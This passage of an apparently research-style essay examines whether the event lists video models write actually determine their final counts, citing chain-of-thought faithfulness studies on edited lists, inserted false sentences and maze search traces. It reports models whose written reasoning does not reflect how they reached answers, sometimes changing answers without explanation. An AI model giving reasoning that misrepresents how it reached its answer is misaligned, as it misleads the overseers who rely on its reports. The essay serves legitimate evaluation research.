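|---|---|
| The reported times match the true ones | Some matches may be luck |
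| The model detected every contact it listed | It may have detected two and filled in the rest from the regular rhythm |
| It hadn't settled on a total before writing the list | It may have settled on "four" and then written four suitable times |
| It took the total from the list | It may have listed the contacts correctly and got "four" some other way |

A model may settle on the total first even though the list comes first in its reply. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) makes the point that a model writes its reasoning before its answer, but that this doesn't make the reasoning the cause of the answer. A model has the whole video before it writes the first line of its list. (Teja and colleagues' image models often answered correctly before the supporting layers had even arrived.)

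A wrong report can also accurately describe how the model got its answer, if the model counted events that it had wrongly detected. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), a test in which models compare similar images, separates failures to perceive a difference from reasoning that departs from what the model perceived. The seven cup swaps that Gemini 3 Flash reported but that never happened could come from a failure of perception, or the model could have made them up while writing and then based its answer on what it had written.

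### The same accuracy without a list

If a model needs a written list to get the total right, its accuracy should fall when nobody asks for one. Gemini 3.6 Flash counted wall contacts correctly in 19.6 percent of clips with the ledger prompt and 20.4 percent with the direct prompt. This comparison is weak evidence about the value of a list, because Gemini gave more contact times with the direct prompt than with the ledger prompt.

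GPT-5.6 Sol is a better test because it gave almost no times with the direct prompt. Baskar and colleagues ran all five prompts on it at two frames per second.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Reporting ratio | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 39.5% | 0.48 | 42.4% |
| Direct | 35.5% | 0.01 | 1.4% |
| Verification | 35.1% | 0.39 | 44.6% |
| Ledger | 34.9% | 0.86 | 60.7% |
| Thinking | 29.9% | 0.05 | 5.6% |

The ledger prompt produced by far the best reports, but GPT-5.6 Sol answered about as accurately with it as with no list. So the model didn't need a visible list to reach its usual accuracy. With about 1,460 videos per prompt, though, the comparison could easily miss a true gain or loss of three points.

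The model may use the list it writes and still be wrong as often as when it writes none. It may count from the list when there is one and from the frames when there isn't. Or it may make a list in hidden reasoning even when it doesn't write one in its answer.

An evaluator could learn more by comparing the answers clip by clip. If GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same number with both prompts for nearly every clip, including the same wrong numbers, writing the list probably changed little. If it was right about different clips with each prompt, the list affected the answers even though the average stayed the same.

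### Wrong totals after good lists

At one frame per second, 29.7 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's trials had a list that passed the 0.80 threshold but a wrong total. The published rates imply that another 5 or 6 percent had a passing list and a correct total. More than four in five passing lists therefore came with a wrong total, compared with about one in seven for Gemini.

GPT-5.6 Sol was even less likely to be right after a passing list (14 to 18 percent) than after a failing one (24 or 25 percent). This suggests that the model didn't take its totals from its lists, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because a list can pass with an event missing. The audit would class each of these three possible replies to a clip with three events as a reasoning failure.

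| Events listed | Last running count | Final answer | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the three | 2 | 2 | The list is incomplete, but the answer agrees with it |
| All three | 4 | 4 | The running count went wrong, and the answer agrees with the count |
| All three | 3 | 4 | The answer departs from both the list and the count |

Only the reply that ends its ledger on 3 and then answers "four" gives an answer that clearly doesn't match its report. Given GPT-5.6 Sol's low recall, many of the 29.7 percent were probably incomplete lists, which would fit a model that counts its own list faithfully. A list with an event missing also passes more easily when the sequence is longer, which would help explain why the lists that passed had worse totals.

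An answer that agrees with the list of reported events may not have come from it, because a model that had already settled on the answer "two" would list two events.

### Changing the list, the video or the length

To test whether the list affects the answer, an evaluator has to change the list and let the model continue. If the list gives contacts at 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds, the evaluator could delete the last line and ask the model to finish the reply. An answer of "three" would mean that the model followed the edited list.

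An answer of "four" would be harder to interpret, because the video still shows four contacts. The model may have noticed that one was missing from the list and corrected the total, which is what a user would want. It would also be better to remove the running counts from the list before the test, because the model could otherwise copy the last number without counting.

Rendered clips are easy to change. The evaluator could render the same clip without the last contact and check whether the list and the answer both drop to three. If they do, both depend on the video, but the answer may still not depend on the list. To test that, the evaluator could pair the new video with the old list of four contacts. The answer would then be "four" if it depends on the list and "three" if it depends on the video.

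The evaluator could also cut the list after the contact at 5 seconds and ask for the answer immediately. If the model still answered "four", it didn't need the remaining lines.

No published trace audit seems to include these tests. Researchers began running them on other kinds of written reasoning from language models in 2023. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes cutting off the reasoning after each sentence to find when the answer stops changing. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) uses this test and also adds mistakes to the reasoning. Models changed their answers most often when the reasoning consisted of separately answered subquestions, so the link between reasoning and answer depends partly on how the task is set up.

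### Answers after an edited list

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to editing a list of events. It uses tasks in which a model writes a structured list and a fixed rule turns that list into the answer. In one task, the model marks items on a chemistry grading checklist as true or false and adds up the points. In another, it writes down the values of variables as a short program runs, then gives the program's output. The researchers changed an entry in the list and asked the model for the answer again.

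| Model | Task | Answer fits the model's own list | Answers fit both the original and the edited list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Grading checklist | 85% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Grading checklist | 70% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | Program values | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3-235B | Program values | 74% | 16% |

Answers that fit a model's own list are therefore weak evidence that it used the list. The drop was much larger for programs, probably because the model could still read the code and work out the output from it. A video model can likewise still use the frames after it has written its list. However, counting a few lines is easier than following a program, which might make a model more likely to use the list.

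Somov and colleagues also had models pass the list to a tool that computed the answer. In most cases, this reduced the gap between the two measures to less than three percentage points. They attribute much of the original gap to difficulty with the computation, though for programs they attribute it to models bypassing the list. The results with the tool can't show which explanation is right, because the model only has to copy the list correctly when the tool computes the answer.

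A developer who wants a count to be based on the events a model reports can have a program count them and return that number. This makes the answer depend on the list, so any missed or invented event visibly affects the total.

Other models do depend heavily on what they write. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B chains of two to six made-up facts to look up, such as which word is related to another. When they replaced a step in the model's text, the final answer changed to the one implied by the edit 88.2 percent of the time.

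They then left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations at the same step with activations from a run in which that step had a different result. The model gave the predicted answer 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent when they replaced activations at a random position. They conclude that text edits overstate how much the original steps matter. That may be right, but some of the gap may come from limits of the internal method, which changed the answer only 83 percent of the time even when they used it on the underlying fact in the prompt.

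The result also depended on the model. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the internal test gave 68 percent on chains of two facts and 30 percent on chains of six. These puzzles offer few shortcuts, but a video model can often guess a small count.

### When the picture contradicts the text

Image models often follow their own text even when the picture contradicts it. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, inserted one false sentence at the start of a model's reasoning, such as a wrong colour for a bathroom wall. They tested ten open-weight models, each on questions it had answered correctly both without help and after a true sentence. On everyday photographs, the models gave the answer implied by the false sentence 46.0 percent of the time and the correct answer 49.8 percent of the time. With a neutral sentence in the same place, they answered correctly 94.3 percent of the time,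 so inserting a sentence did little harm in itself.

The models recovered more often on charts (69.1 percent) and printed mathematics problems (77.6 percent). When the researchers replaced the photographs with written descriptions, average recovery rose from 50 to 86 percent. Checking a sentence against a picture was evidently harder for these models than checking it against text.

An invented contact in a list of events may cause a wrong total as well as being a sign of poor perception. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which video models corrected inserted reasoning errors in fewer than 10 percent of cases. Inserting text shows how text can affect an answer, but the model's own text may have less effect in an ordinary reply, where the text and the answer may both come from the picture.

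Recovery also depends on where the false sentence appears. Moving it from the reasoning to the user's prompt raised Kimi-VL-A3B's recovery on photographs from 17 to 64 percent but lowered Gemma-4-26B's from 84 to 37 percent. Pasting an edited list into a new prompt would therefore test something different from editing the model's reply.

In 2,914 replies, the reasoning ended with the false answer, but in 742 of those (25 percent) the model then gave the correct one. In at least one published example, the model inspected the image again after the reasoning had ended. In more than half of all recoveries, the model never mentioned the false sentence, so a reader would see a false statement followed by a correct answer, with no explanation for the change.

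Changing visual evidence has had less effect than changing text. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that zoom in on parts of an image while they reason. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced the enlarged parts with the wrong parts of the image, but changed much more when they put mistakes in the text. The models still had the full image, so they may not have needed the enlargements. Even so, an enlarged region in a reply is poor evidence that the answer came from that region. By contrast, answers got worse when Kim and colleagues supplied wrong time intervals for videos as text.

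### Answers that settle early

Recent models often settle on an answer long before they finish writing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely the final answer was after each step of a model's reasoning. The models typically switched suddenly from passing guesses to one stable answer, often in a single step. Later steps left the answer's probability unchanged, and stopping at the switch shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with almost no loss of accuracy.

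If a video model lists four contacts but its answer became stable after the second, the last two lines couldn't have determined the answer. The list could still describe the process accurately, because the model might have detected all four contacts in the frames, settled on "four", and then written them down. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* likewise warns that whether reasoning was written before or after the model settled on an answer doesn't establish whether the reasoning is faithful.

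A small effect from a single edit is also hard to interpret. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or removing one step seldom matters, because a model can recover the correct answer from other steps. In a ledger, the running count repeats information from earlier lines, so an evaluator should remove several events, along with their counts, before concluding that the list had no effect. *LIFT* (2025) measures how much the answer's probability falls when a step and everything after it are missing. This measure is more sensitive because it can reveal an effect even when the answer stays the same.

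### Correct paths with invalid search traces

A program can check some reasoning traces as strictly as it can check a renderer's log. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Before each path, the training examples showed the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. Each line recorded a square that the algorithm had added to its candidates or finished exploring, along with the square's distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal.

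The checker replays the model's trace line by line. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, explores a square that isn't on the list, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives. The researchers also trained models on traces swapped between mazes, so each trace had the right form but belonged to a different maze.

| Maze type | Training examples | Correct paths | Share of correct paths with a valid trace |
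|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Without loops | Paths and correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Paths and swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls | Paths and correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Paths and swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% |

Under the checker's rules, a valid trace has to reach the goal and produce the path the model gives, so it practically guarantees a correct path. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that trace validity doesn't reliably predict a correct path, since otherwise every correct path would have a valid trace. But this reasoning shows only that a correct path doesn't guarantee a valid trace.

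The link weakened on harder mazes. In a separate test with less training data, 87.9 percent of correct paths had valid traces for mazes of the trained difficulty, but only 51.8 percent did for the hardest mazes. Some decline is inevitable because harder mazes need longer traces and a single bad line invalidates the whole trace. But if errors were equally likely at every point, the share would have fallen only to about 78 percent, based on the midpoint of each length range.

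Reinforcement learning on the final path raised accuracy on the mazes with random walls from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. The share of these mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace fell from about 46 to 39 percent. On the mazes without loops, accuracy rose and validity stayed high, so this training doesn't always damage traces.

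The swapped traces are the strongest evidence that a trace can help a model without describing how it solves the problem. They don't show that the models trained on correct traces ignored those traces, because the researchers didn't edit them and check whether the path changed. The models are also tiny by current standards, though a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model gave largely similar results. Valmeekam and colleagues accept that intermediate text can have a meaning people can interpret, but they object to assuming that it does. They recommend outside checks on a model's solutions for safety-critical uses.

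### What a reader can do with an accurate list

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether the list produced the answer. Someone reviewing a factory recording may want to know when a machine jammed. If the list gives the right times, the reviewer can go straight to them, confirm each jam and count the jams, even if the model determined the total before writing the list.

Checking the listed times can reveal only invented or mistimed jams, so the reviewer still needs a way to find jams missing from the list. A trace audit on similar recordings could show how often the model misses events.

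Whether the reported events produced the total matters more when the reviewer can't check the events and trusts the total because the list is detailed. It also matters to a developer who wants to correct the answer by correcting the list, because the model may still give the old total.
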